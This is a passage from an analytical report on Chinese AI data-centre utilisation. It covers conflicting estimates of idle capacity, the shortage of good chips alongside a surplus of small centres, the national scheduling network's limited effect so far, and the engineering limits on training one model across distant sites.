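A scheduling platform can find customers for the 3,600 installed chips that nobody has booked. But it can't fill the 1,000 empty places, and it normally has no right to the idle hours of chips that a customer has paid for.

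Writers often mix up these rates. The NDRC's 60 per cent target for the end of 2025 applied to the rack-up rate, but The Strategist called it a utilisation rate, and the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone described it as the share of data centres "online". The data centre in the example would easily meet the target even with almost three-quarters of its planned capacity idle.

Comparisons with other countries also mix different measures. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares a Chinese utilization rate of 36.8 per cent with a North American vacancy rate of about 1 per cent. The vacancy rate is the share of space that nobody has leased, so an American data centre with every rack leased and half its chips idle would have a vacancy rate of zero.

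Even a busy chip rarely reaches its rated speed. In large training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips, and CAICT found in 2025 that a training cluster reaching 40 to 50 per cent of its theoretical speed was performing fairly well. If the 2,700 working chips in the example ran at 45 per cent of their rated speed, they would deliver about 13.5 per cent of the capacity that the centre's 9,000 chips add to the national total.

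This matters for a figure that Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gave at an industry event in Shanghai in mid-2026. Zhang said that China's AI computing centres use less than 30 per cent of their chips' capacity on average, and explained it with a formula:

$$\text{productive compute} = \text{rated compute} \times \underbrace{0.6}_{\text{efficiency}} \times \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{load}}$$

Efficiency here is how fast the chips run compared with their rating, and load is how fully customers' work occupies them. On Zhang's numbers, half of the capacity lacks work, and another 20 per cent is lost because the busy chips run below their rated speed. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), a column on the business site Huxiu, counted both losses as idleness when it concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on compute goes to idle machines. A perfect scheduler could raise useful output from 30 to 60 per cent of rated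 capacity, and the rest would have to come from better software and faster connections between chips.

### What the estimates measured

The estimate for 2024 comes from the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC, and Che reported it to foreign readers in *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article. Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review popularised the 80 per cent figure in a March 2025 investigation, which AIwire summarised in *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Reuters published its sources' estimates that July. The CAICT and Inspur figures appear in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), another Huxiu column.

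| Period | Estimate | What it covers | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | under 5% used | ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Centre |
| March 2025 | up to 80% unused | newly built computing resources | Chinese news outlets |
| July 2025 | 20–30% used | data centres; measure not stated | four Reuters sources |
| All of 2025 | 36.8% used | card-hours supplied and used | CAICT |
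| Mid-2026 | under 30% used | AI chips; efficiency and load combined | Tencent Cloud |
| Mid-2026 | about 30% used | AI computing centres; measure not stated | Inspur's AI research institute |

The lowest figure has almost no bearing on AI because it covers central processing units, the general-purpose processors that run everyday software, in servers that organisations own themselves. Such a server spends most of the day waiting for someone to open a file or place an order. An AI computing centre mostly uses different chips. The same article has a more useful remark from Helen Fang of the bank HSBC, who said that the idle government-backed centres tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

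Chen spoke to contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company, and they described builders in financial trouble. However, she took the 80 per cent from Chinese news outlets, and it applied only to newly built capacity. A new centre usually needs time to install machines and find customers, so low use in its first months doesn't prove that it will stay empty. The bank JPMorgan later made the broader claim that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle, according to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (Guancha, 2026). Guancha, a Shanghai news site, objected that this figure mixes AI centres with ordinary hosting, cloud and supercomputing facilities.

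The four people who spoke to Reuters broadly agreed, which lends their accounts some weight, but it is unclear which rate they meant. Reuters' count of more than 100 cancelled projects is firmer because it rests on procurement documents. The cancellations show that local governments had begun to doubt the returns, but not how busy existing machines were, since most cancelled projects probably never had any machines.

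CAICT's figure has the clearest method. Suppliers offered about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing in 2025 and customers used about 1.4 billion, which gives a utilisation rate of 36.8 per cent. Both Huxiu columns and 郭 treat this as the rate for the whole country.

CAICT's count of 3.8 billion card-hours in a year must leave out most of the country's AI chips. About 434,000 cards running around the clock could supply that many. Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million AI cards in 2024 alone, according to an IDC estimate that CAICT cites, and those could supply nearly 24 billion card-hours a year. The count most likely omits the chips that big technology companies keep for themselves, which also seem to be missing from the NDA's monitoring platform.

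On this view, the 36.8 per cent applies to the market for rented compute, where a scheduling platform operates. The figure would then be compatible with Wu's statement about Alibaba, and the true national average would be higher. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business gave this view some support in November 2026, when he put rentals at only 5 per cent of China's total compute supply.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

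In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) reported in July that demand for AI services had caused a shortage of advanced capacity, while software problems and poor coordination left some lower-tier and mid-tier machines underused.

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, published in September, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) disputed the idea that China's data centres are empty. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had tracked more than 1,000 facilities building by building and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, more than in any country except the United States. Developers had set dates for about another 20 gigawatts. ByteDance alone occupied about a fifth of the finished capacity, nearly all of it rented.

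But Everlyn and her co-authors also found high vacancy and fierce price competition. They traced both to the industry's history. Chinese developers had mostly built for small tenants, whereas American ones had long built large campuses for a handful of giant companies. When AI firms began to look for large blocks of capacity, much of the empty space didn't suit them.

The SemiAnalysis count is in gigawatts, which measure how much electricity a building can take, not how many chips it holds or how heavily they are used. The count is good evidence that big tenants are filling big buildings, but it can't settle the argument about small centres with a few hundred cards each.

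郭 offers more detail on those. The rates below combine several Chinese sources, and the commentary does not explain how each was measured.

| Size of AI computing centre | Reported use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 cards or more | rack-up above 70%; server use 25–40% |
| About 1,000 cards, leading projects | 60–85% |
| About 1,000 cards, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% |
| Under 500 cards | no rate given; most lose money |

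Server use is low at the largest centres, which seems at odds with reports of a shortage. The rate may include efficiency as well as load, since a fully booked training cluster might well reach only 25 to 40 per cent of its rated speed. If the rate measures only load, even some of the largest clusters have spare chips.

The make of chip seems to matter at least as much as the size of the centre. According to 郭, centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend cards are running at almost full load and have already sold the capacity they plan to add, while most centres with lesser-known brands are idle. Some high-end cards are still worth 70 per cent of their original price after five years, because customers' programs already run on them.

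In one bad case, a centre with about 1,000 cards in a western city had installed less than half of its capacity, and the installed servers were busy less than 30 per cent of the time. The centre was therefore using under 15 per cent of the capacity its owner had planned. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run, according to Guancha, which took the case from the newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

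Zheng, who proposed the three rates, also described three mismatches that allow a shortage and a surplus of computing power to exist at the same time. One is a mismatch in the type of machine, because training and inference need clusters of very different sizes, and scheduling can't change a cluster's size.

Capacity is also tight at busy hours and idle at others, and operators don't yet charge less during quiet hours. Sending work to another province would help little, because all of China officially keeps Beijing time and many users are busy at the same hours. Discounts for jobs that can wait until night would help more.

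East Data West Computing was supposed to solve the geographic mismatch between computing capacity and demand. In June 2026 the western provinces had 32.6 per cent of China's AI capacity, but market estimates cited by 郭 gave them only 11 per cent of demand. The eastern provinces had 55.9 per cent of capacity and 74 per cent of demand. This doesn't necessarily mean that western capacity is idle, because a company in Shanghai that trains its model in Guizhou presumably counts as eastern demand. The gap is the amount of work that would have to be sent west, and the figures don't show how much already is.

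Rental prices are the best check on claims of a shortage, because suppliers with idle machines cannot easily charge more. The monthly rent for a server with Nvidia H100 chips in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to CFi's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). If the server has the usual eight cards, the rent per card-hour rose from about 11 to 17 yuan. CFi, a financial news service, was writing for investors in rental companies and did not name the index behind the figures.

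These rents are also for the scarcest kind of chip, because export controls stop suppliers from buying more when prices rise. Rents for little-known Chinese cards could be falling at the same time. In November the price-reporting company SMM launched a rental index covering several chip models. After some months, it should show whether the shortage has spread to the cards that were standing idle.

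Some other evidence for a shortage is weaker than it appears. 郭 calculated a shortfall of about 17 per cent in high-end compute by treating a forecast of supply as demand. The calculation compared the 2,185 EFLOPS that existed in June with 2,576.5 EFLOPS, the capacity that IDC and the server maker Inspur expected China to have in 2026, according to a China Science Daily report on their *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告*. China had already passed that forecast by the end of September, when MIIT counted 2,592 EFLOPS, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). IDC and Inspur do predict that supply will meet only 71 per cent of demand for AI compute in 2027, but that figure is global.

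Xie said Chinese demand was growing three times as fast as supply. CFi, citing an unnamed research note, reported growth of 417 per cent for demand and 128 per cent for supply. The ratio is about the same, so both claims may come from a single estimate.

On balance, China has both a shortage of good chips in large clusters and a surplus of small centres with unpopular chips. This weakens the case for using idle capacity as a reserve for one enormous project, because few of the idle machines would be of the same familiar make.

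### Other reasons for fuller data centres

The estimates don't show whether data centres are fuller than before, let alone whether the national computing network has filled them. They use different measures and cover different centres, so the difference between Reuters' 20 to 30 per cent in July 2025 and CAICT's 36.8 per cent for that year doesn't show that they filled up.

Capacity is also growing so fast that customers may use much more computing without raising the utilisation rate. MIIT's total rose by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026. If customers were using 36.8 per cent of capacity at the start of such a year, their use would have to rise by 146 per cent to keep the rate the same, and by about 234 per cent to bring it up to 50 per cent.

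Customers are clearly using AI models much more. China's models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and about 140 trillion in March 2026, according to a CAICT report described in *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026). Models process tokens when they read a question and when they write an answer. Much of the growth comes from chatbots and AI agents, and an agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on one task.

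Electricity use points the same way. Internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours between January and mid-September 2026, over 40 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, according to China Electricity Council figures in 钛媒体's *日均Token调用量实现千倍级增长，今年以来互联网数据服务业用电量超600亿千瓦时* (2026). Chips draw far more power when they are working, so electricity use partly reflects real activity. But the total also includes ordinary servers and new buildings, and can't be converted into a rate of use for AI chips.

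Where data centres have become fuller, the rise in inference is probably the main reason. It started in 2024, long before any national platform could send work around the country. Inference also suits small centres better than training does. CAICT describes a centre in Lichuan, in the mountains of Hubei, that filled more than 80 per cent of its capacity within three months of offering models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and iFlytek. A centre in Ningbo, on the east coast, has kept its use above 80 per cent since opening in January 2023 and serves more than 40 organisations. CAICT does not credit a national scheduler for either centre's success.

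Leasing can also fill a data centre without any platform. ByteDance can lease a whole building under one contract and decide for itself what to run there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggested that China's big technology companies might rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, which would help explain why they spend so much less on infrastructure than their American rivals. If that is right, ordinary leases have filled a good deal of state-built capacity.

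The NDRC's restrictions since March 2025 should also raise the average rate by keeping new empty centres out of the count. Cancelling a badly planned centre or closing an old one improves the national figure without adding customers. The effect may be small so far, because construction continues. In June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to 赛格大道. In July a developer in Qingyang, Gansu, started work on a 5.1 billion yuan centre whose first phase has 8,860 racks.

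Chip shortages push data centre use both up and down. 赛格大道 reports, without giving a source, that China's main advanced chipmaker, SMIC, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced production line, while demand for Chinese-made AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Customers who can't get the chips they want may settle for others, which would use idle machines. But data centre owners who can't buy chips are left with empty racks. One computing park in the west has a new hall for 100,000 Chinese cards, but less than 20 per cent of it is filled, and a scheduler can't send jobs to the empty part.

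Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, partly because they can get better ones there. 赛格大道 expects this to become harder. If it does, more of their work will return to China, and domestic centres will fill up for reasons unrelated to the network.

### What the network has contributed so far

The network has had little time to make a difference, so the national platforms can't explain much of what happened before the autumn of 2026. The NDA began to connect monitoring with scheduling only in August 2026, the same month MIIT named the provinces that would build regional nodes. 郭, who supports the project, wrote in October that linking AI computing centres was still at an early stage, although MIIT's system of nodes had connected 578 pools of compute across all 31 provincial-level regions.

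Company and city platforms are older. The three telecoms carriers, Alibaba Cloud and the data centre company GDS already schedule work among their own sites, which may have reduced idle time there. CAICT argued in 2025 that joining a scheduling platform helps a centre raise its utilization by bringing in customers from other regions. The argument is reasonable, but CAICT gives no utilization rates from before and after a centre joined.

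It does give enough detail about one city for a rough test. By late 2025 the platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, had connected 20 computing centres with a total capacity of 3,555 PFLOPS and sold 23.99 million yuan of compute to 17 companies. At 12 yuan per card-hour, the price assumed earlier for Shanghai, those sales would be about 2 million card-hours, or 230 cards running for a year. The connected capacity equals about 4,600 Huawei Ascend 910C chips at FP16. If the sales took a year, they used about 5 per cent of the platform's capacity.

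The share could be somewhat higher or lower, since Wuxi's cards may be slower and cheaper than the 910C and CAICT does not give the period of the sales. The centres may also have sold far more directly to their own customers. But a contribution of around 5 per cent would not make an idle centre busy. The private marketplace Suanjia makes a similarly small contribution nationally. Its total supply over several years is less than 3 per cent of the card-hours that CAICT counted as used in 2025.

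Officials could calculate the same share for the whole network if they published how many card-hours the platforms sell:

$$\text{dispatched share} = \frac{\text{card-hours of jobs sent through the platform}}{\text{card-hours available at connected centres}}$$

If that share rose from 2 to 20 per cent while direct sales held steady, that would be good evidence that the network was filling data centres. Officials do publish the number of connected centres, but that number can grow for years without the network bringing in any extra computing jobs.

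A stricter test would compare centres that joined a platform with similar ones that did not. Suppose use rose from 30 to 48 per cent over a year at the connected centres, and from 30 to 42 per cent at the unconnected ones. Inference demand and chip shortages affect both groups, so the 12-point rise at the unconnected centres is an estimate of how much use would have risen without the platform. The remaining 6 points at the connected centres could be the platform's effect.

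This comparison could still mislead, because owners with idle machines have the strongest reason to join. The connected and unconnected centres should therefore start with the same rate of use and have similar chips and locations. A platform might also take customers from unconnected centres, which would look like success in the comparison but leave the country with as many idle chips as before. Officials would also need to check that total use had risen.

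Much of the necessary data already exists. Xiamen's daily reports contain hourly readings of how busy each customer's processors are, and other city platforms may collect something similar. For centres outside the platforms, the NDRC could repeat its March 2025 census, in which Shanghai, for example, asked every company for its rack-up rate. A second census would also need to ask for working hours.

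## Whether distant data centres can train one model together

Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would work as one 10,000-chip machine only if they all trained the same model at the same time. Engineers have trained models this way across a few distant sites. The loss in training speed and model quality depends on the number of chips, the speed of the lines between sites, and how often the sites have to exchange results.

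### The cost of one exchange

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a small correction to each of the model's internal numbers, called parameters. If two sites each hold a full copy of the model and process half of the batch, they get different corrections, so they have to exchange them and apply the average before the next step. Otherwise the owner ends up with two different models, each trained on half of the data.

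Every parameter has its own correction, so the exchange is as large as the model. Between two sites it takes

$$T = \frac{8\,b\,N}{B} + \frac{L}{c}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes for each correction, $B$ the speed of the line in bits per second, $L$ the length of the fibre and $c$ the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 kilometres per second.

For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, the exchange is 200 gigabytes (GB). Before any overhead, that takes 16 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, or 0.16 seconds at 10 terabits per second (Tbit/s). A distance of 2,000 kilometres over fibre adds about 10 milliseconds each way. This is less than a thousandth of the total on the slower line, so the line's capacity matters far more than its length.

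How much a 16-second exchange slows training depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the 100-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 2.4 billion billion calculations per step. The figures in the table are for chips like Huawei's Ascend 910C, assumed to run at 40 per cent of their rated speed and sit idle during each exchange.

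| Chips at both sites together | Computing time per step | Share of time spent computing, 100 Gbit/s | Share of time spent computing, 10 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 320 seconds | 95% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 7.7 seconds | 32% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.77 seconds | 5% | 82% |

Real systems do somewhat better, because they can send the first corrections while the chips calculate the rest. But more chips still finish each step's calculations sooner, while the amount of data exchanged stays the same. A trial with a few dozen chips can therefore run well on a line that would severely slow a large training run.

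### Splitting the model between sites

The sites can split the model between them instead of each holding a full copy. A language model processes text in a series of layers, so one site can hold the first half of the layers and another the second half. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. The first site sends its intermediate results to the second, which sends back the information the first needs to correct its layers.

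The amount of data then depends on the length of the text and the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). With 4 million tokens and a width of 10,000, each site sends about 80 GB per step instead of 200 GB, and can spread the transfer over the whole step. *CrossPipe* (2025), a study of training across data centres, found this approach the most feasible. Engineers can also split individual layers between chips, but those chips must exchange results so often that they normally sit in the same server.

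The drawback of a pipeline is waiting. If one delivery arrives late, the next piece of text starts late too, and the delay spreads through the rest of the step. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, reduced the waiting by letting the first site work further ahead before it needs an answer. The delay they can hide is

$$T_{\text{hidden}} = \Delta N \times \frac{T_F + T_B}{2}$$

where $\Delta N$ is the number of extra pieces of text the first site processes in advance, and $T_F$ and $T_B$ are the times for one piece to pass forward and backward through a stage. If these are 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, each extra piece hides 0.15 seconds of delay, which is 15 times the light delay over 2,000 kilometres. But each extra piece also takes up memory on the chips, which limits how far ahead the site can work.

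Dai and colleagues tested joint training across three data centre regions, using 64 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, lines with a total capacity of 3.2 Tbit/s over 120 kilometres, and models with 13 billion and 72 billion parameters. Compared with an older schedule on the same equipment, a newer one cut the share of time that chips stood idle by up to 79 per cent. It shortened the training steps by only about 9 per cent, because the chips had not been idle for long in the first place. The test does not show how much slower training was across three regions than in one.

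### Exchanging results less often

Sites can also train separately for a while and then combine what they have learned. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method of this kind, DiLoCo. Each site starts from the same parameters $\theta$ and trains alone for $H$ steps, often several hundred. The sites then average how far their parameters have moved:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

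Here $M$ is the number of sites and $\theta_m$ the parameters at site $m$. The system uses $\Delta$ to update the shared model, keeping some momentum from earlier updates, and sends the updated model back to every site. If the sites exchange results every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data. In the example with 10,000 chips, 500 steps take about 385 seconds, so a 16-second exchange takes only 4 per cent of the time.

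The first DiLoCo models had at most 400 million parameters. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep training, so the network link doesn't have to carry the whole model at once.

Less frequent exchanges can make the model worse, because the copies drift further apart. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) includes a small comparison using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged results every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps and 36.4 when they did so every 512 steps. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging every step, so differences this small may be partly chance.

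Google's newest version does better. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that trained at their own pace. This method matched ordinary training with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, the average score on text tests was 69.8, against 70.1 for ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such training, reports that earlier research also found that these methods improve as models grow. That is encouraging for joining distant sites, though 9 billion parameters is less than a tenth of the size of the model in the example.

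The largest model trained with a DiLoCo-type method in these studies comes from a subsidiary of China Mobile and a partner firm. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 Nvidia A800 chips, using software to limit the connections to 1 Gbit/s. They calculated that at this speed, three sites training a 100-billion-parameter model would compute for only about eight minutes, then need 1.18 hours to exchange uncompressed updates. They therefore compressed the updates by using four bits per number and dropping less important patterns. They also sent each update in the background while the chips worked on the next steps.

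The training ran 357 times as fast as ordinary training over the same slow connections, but no one would choose ordinary training over such connections for a model this large. On a fast local network, 160 A800 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed should process about 31,000 tokens per second. Qi and colleagues reached 3,728, roughly an eighth of that.

The model was clearly worse than one trained the ordinary way, though they called the drop in quality "negligible". After 4,000 steps its loss, another measure of prediction error, was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Those figures correspond to perplexities of about 67 and 49. Without compression the loss was 4.02, so compression caused more than half of the gap. A faster line would need less compression and should give a better model.

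### Unlike chips and slow sites

China's data centres use chips from many makers, and their rated speeds are a poor guide to how well they work together. *MemX* (2026) describes two makers' chips rated at 300 and 256 TFLOPS, but one trained about 1.9 times as fast as the other, mainly because its software was better. The faster chip also had less memory. For both chips to take the same time on a 32-layer model, the faster one would have to handle 21 layers, but its memory had room for only eight.

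This problem is worst when engineers split the model by layers, because the slowest stage holds up all the others. If each site holds a full copy of the model, engineers can give the slower site less text, but the chips still have to average their corrections at every step. The standard software for this averaging assumes identical chips and struggles with mixed ones, according to *HetCCL* (2026), which proposes a replacement. Good engineering can solve much of this. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached up to 98 per cent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

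Methods that exchange results less often cope best with slow sites. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, so that the slowest group ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and then varied the speeds by another 10 per cent. When the system waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work only 84 per cent of the time. When it didn't wait, they worked all the time, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for slower groups kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0. Both generations were Google's, though, and combining Huawei's chips with Nvidia's would be harder.

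### The 98 per cent claim

The best-known Chinese claim about joint training is that computing sites 2,000 kilometres apart could reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre with the same amount of compute. Liu Yunjie, head of the Future Network Test Facility, made the claim to Science and Technology Daily. The facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), is a research network that links 40 cities with more than 55,000 kilometres of optical lines. It passed its national acceptance review in Nanjing on 3 December 2025.

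Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) took this to mean that China's top computing centres could operate as a unified system. It also called the facility the centrepiece of East Data West Computing, but CENI is a testbed for new network technology, and the government planned it in 2013, nine years before launching that programme.

Liu wants to combine sites, and *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommended large-scale cooperation between them to overcome shortages at any one site. He told the newspaper that training a model with around 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 rounds, at about 16 seconds each on CENI. At that rate, training would take about three months. Without the network's guarantees and with competing traffic, each round took over 20 seconds longer,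 which would add nearly four months.

Neither the newspaper nor Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), which repeated the 16-second figure, gave the number of chips, without which the time for one round means little.

Purple Mountain Laboratories, where Liu also works, had published a more detailed account four months earlier. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper on training across sites, describes tests over more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre. The main test joined sites in Qingyang and Hangzhou. The distance and the best result match Liu's claim, so the 98 per cent probably comes from these tests.

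They trained a model with 101 billion parameters on 24 chips, the equivalent of three servers. The chips were Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls.

| Run with 24 chips | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, competing traffic | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, competing traffic, guaranteed capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
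| Two sites, line limited to 400 Mbit/s | 185.3 | 33% |
| Two sites, sending data while computing | 64.4 | 94% |
| One site, larger batch | 210.4 | 100% |
| Two sites, larger batch | 214.8 | 98% |

The researchers split the model by layers, so the sites never had to exchange a full set of corrections. Each step covered about 490,000 tokens and the model's width was 4,096, so each site had to send only about 4 GB per step, a fiftieth of the model's size. At 400 Mbit/s, that takes 80 seconds in each direction, which is consistent with the slow result on the limited line. The settings listed for the other runs don't include the line speed, but an average of about half a gigabit per second would have been enough.

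The result improved to 98 per cent when the researchers made the batch about four times larger, because the chips then spent more time computing for every interruption. The larger batch, about 2.1 million tokens, is a normal size for a large model. The small number of chips limits the result much more. The H20 also has only about 15 per cent of the H100's rated speed at FP16, so each step took longer and the delays mattered less. A 10,000-chip run like the earlier example, split by layers over two sites, would need more than 800 Gbit/s in each direction.

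In the tests, competing traffic made training take two and a half times as long on the ordinary line but hardly affected it on the line with guaranteed capacity. In another run, the researchers added four cards from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX to the 24 Nvidia chips. Speed per card was 95 per cent of the single-site result, although they had also changed how they divided the model.

The researchers also tested what happens when the sites have different owners. All the parts of a training job have to start together, but each owner has its own queue. In one run, the researchers occupied the chips that the job needed in Qingyang. The scheduler found lower-priority work there, displaced it with the user's permission, and then started the job. This goes further than anything the national platforms have publicly demonstrated, but the test used only a handful of servers.

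### What a fast file transfer shows

CENI also became known for moving 72 terabytes of data from the FAST radio telescope between universities in Guizhou and Hubei in 1.6 hours. The Tom's Hardware article *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* calculated a speed of close to 100 Gbit/s. Liu's team said the same transfer would take 699 days over the traditional internet, but that assumes a speed of about 9.5 Mbit/s, which is slower than many home connections.

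The team demonstrated a fairer comparison on the day of the review, using two 50 Gbit/s channels between the universities, one with guaranteed capacity and one without. The guaranteed channel carried about 50 Gbit/s and the ordinary one about 42. When the team added 50 Gbit/s of competing traffic, the ordinary channel fell below 1 Gbit/s, while the guaranteed one kept its speed.

The transfer shows that CENI can move a large dataset quickly and steadily, which is useful for sending a whole job to a distant site. But it doesn't show that two sites can train together. A file transfer can pause for a minute and still finish in time, whereas a pause in joint training can leave thousands of chips idle. The transfer was also small by the standards of training. Its 72 terabytes would cover only 360 exchanges of 200 GB, and Liu's training run has more than 500,000 rounds. If two sites exchanged corrections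 after every round at 100 Gbit/s, the exchanges alone would take about three months.

The same caution applies to China Mobile's 2025 announcement, reported by China Electronics News, that it had sent data at 70 Gbit/s over 5,000 kilometres. At that speed, one exchange for the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 23 seconds.

### The carriers' larger trials

China Telecom has better evidence than CENI that joint training can work with larger numbers of chips. In one trial, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips over 120 kilometres of installed fibre. It reached more than 95 per cent of single-site performance, whether it split the model by layers or kept a copy at each site, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom achieves 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*.

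China Telecom's researchers later published a journal article on a test with Huawei that used 1,024 chips at two data centres 120 kilometres apart. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3 per cent loss of performance. The researchers limited how much traffic left each data centre and gave priority to the most urgent data.

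China Telecom also trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips over a 3.2 Tbit/s line with 500 kilometres of fibre. The training reached 97 to 99 per cent of single-site performance, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The signals travelled the full 500 kilometres, but the fibre ran in a loop between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, which are less than 100 kilometres apart.

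| Trial | Chips | Parameters | Fibre | Line | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 24 | 101 billion | over 2,000 km | not listed | 89–98% |
| Dai and colleagues | 64 | 13 and 72 billion | 120 km | 3.2 Tbit/s in total | not compared |
| Qi and colleagues | 160 | 107 billion | simulated | 1 Gbit/s | not compared |
| China Telecom, first trial | 1,024 | 175 billion | 120 km | 800 Gbit/s per wavelength | over 95% |
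| China Telecom, longer trial | 1,024 | 177 billion | 500 km | 3.2 Tbit/s | 97–99% |

The longer trial's result comes from a company announcement, but it is plausible. A full set of corrections for 177 billion parameters is 354 GB, which takes about 0.9 seconds to send at 3.2 Tbit/s. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 1,024 chips like the Ascend 910C would compute for about 13 seconds per step. Exchanging the corrections would add at most about 7 per cent to each step, and less if the system sent some of them while the chips were still computing.

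Chinese researchers are also trying to train models across distant data centres that use different chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, trained a model with China Telecom and China Unicom across 1,500 kilometres on mixed chips, but Purple Mountain Laboratories complained that such projects reveal few details. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the same laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, presents a system for linking different kinds of clusters without making them work in step.

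Purple Mountain Laboratories added that earlier Chinese trials had not joined sites with different owners, and that engineers had set up most of the trials by hand. A national network would routinely have to join such sites without manual setup.

### Which sites could work as one

The estimates below are for the same ten sites with 1,000 chips each, using the 100-billion-parameter model and the same assumptions as before. To average their corrections, the sites each have to send about 360 GB, because the data passes from site to site.

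| Arrangement | Line between sites | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 10,000 chips | none | 30 days |
| One site with 1,000 chips | none | 300 days |
| Ten sites, exchange at every step | 100 Gbit/s | over 3 years |
| Ten sites, exchange at every step | 3.2 Tbit/s | about 70 days |
| Ten sites, exchange every 100 steps | 100 Gbit/s | about 41 days |
| Two sites with 5,000 chips, exchange at every step | 3.2 Tbit/s | about 50 days |
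| Two sites with 5,000 chips, exchange at every step | 10 Tbit/s | about 37 days |

If the ten sites exchanged corrections at every step over ordinary lines, the run would take longer than at a single site. Exchanging corrections less often would make the time acceptable but might produce a worse model, and Google's published results for this approach only cover models of up to 9 billion parameters. Sending data while the chips compute would shorten all the multi-site runs.

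The sites that could most easily train together are near each other, have thousands of chips of the same kind and belong to one owner. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation of two linked clusters, found that the best distance between them was 10 to 100 kilometres. Neighbouring data centres in Horinger are closer than that, and Hohhot as a whole has three clusters of at least 10,000 chips. Hohhot and Beijing are about 400 kilometres apart, which is within the distance of China Telecom's longer trial. China Mobile's 10,000-card centres in Hohhot and Harbin are about 1,300 kilometres apart, and no published Chinese trial has joined sites of that size at that distance.

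The many small centres with little-known chips are poor candidates for joint training. Each would need a very fast line and its own software, but would add only a few hundred chips. A single 3.2 Tbit/s line would also take up about 5 per cent of the shared capacity of Guizhou's lines to other provinces.

A laboratory that wanted 20,000 chips but couldn't get enough electricity to run them all in one place would probably join two or three large sites by dedicated lines. A white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories similarly predicts that developers of the largest models will directly connect no more than three sites, with the same chips and preferably in the same city. These developers would have little use for a national scheduler, since they understand the equipment better than the people who rent it to them.

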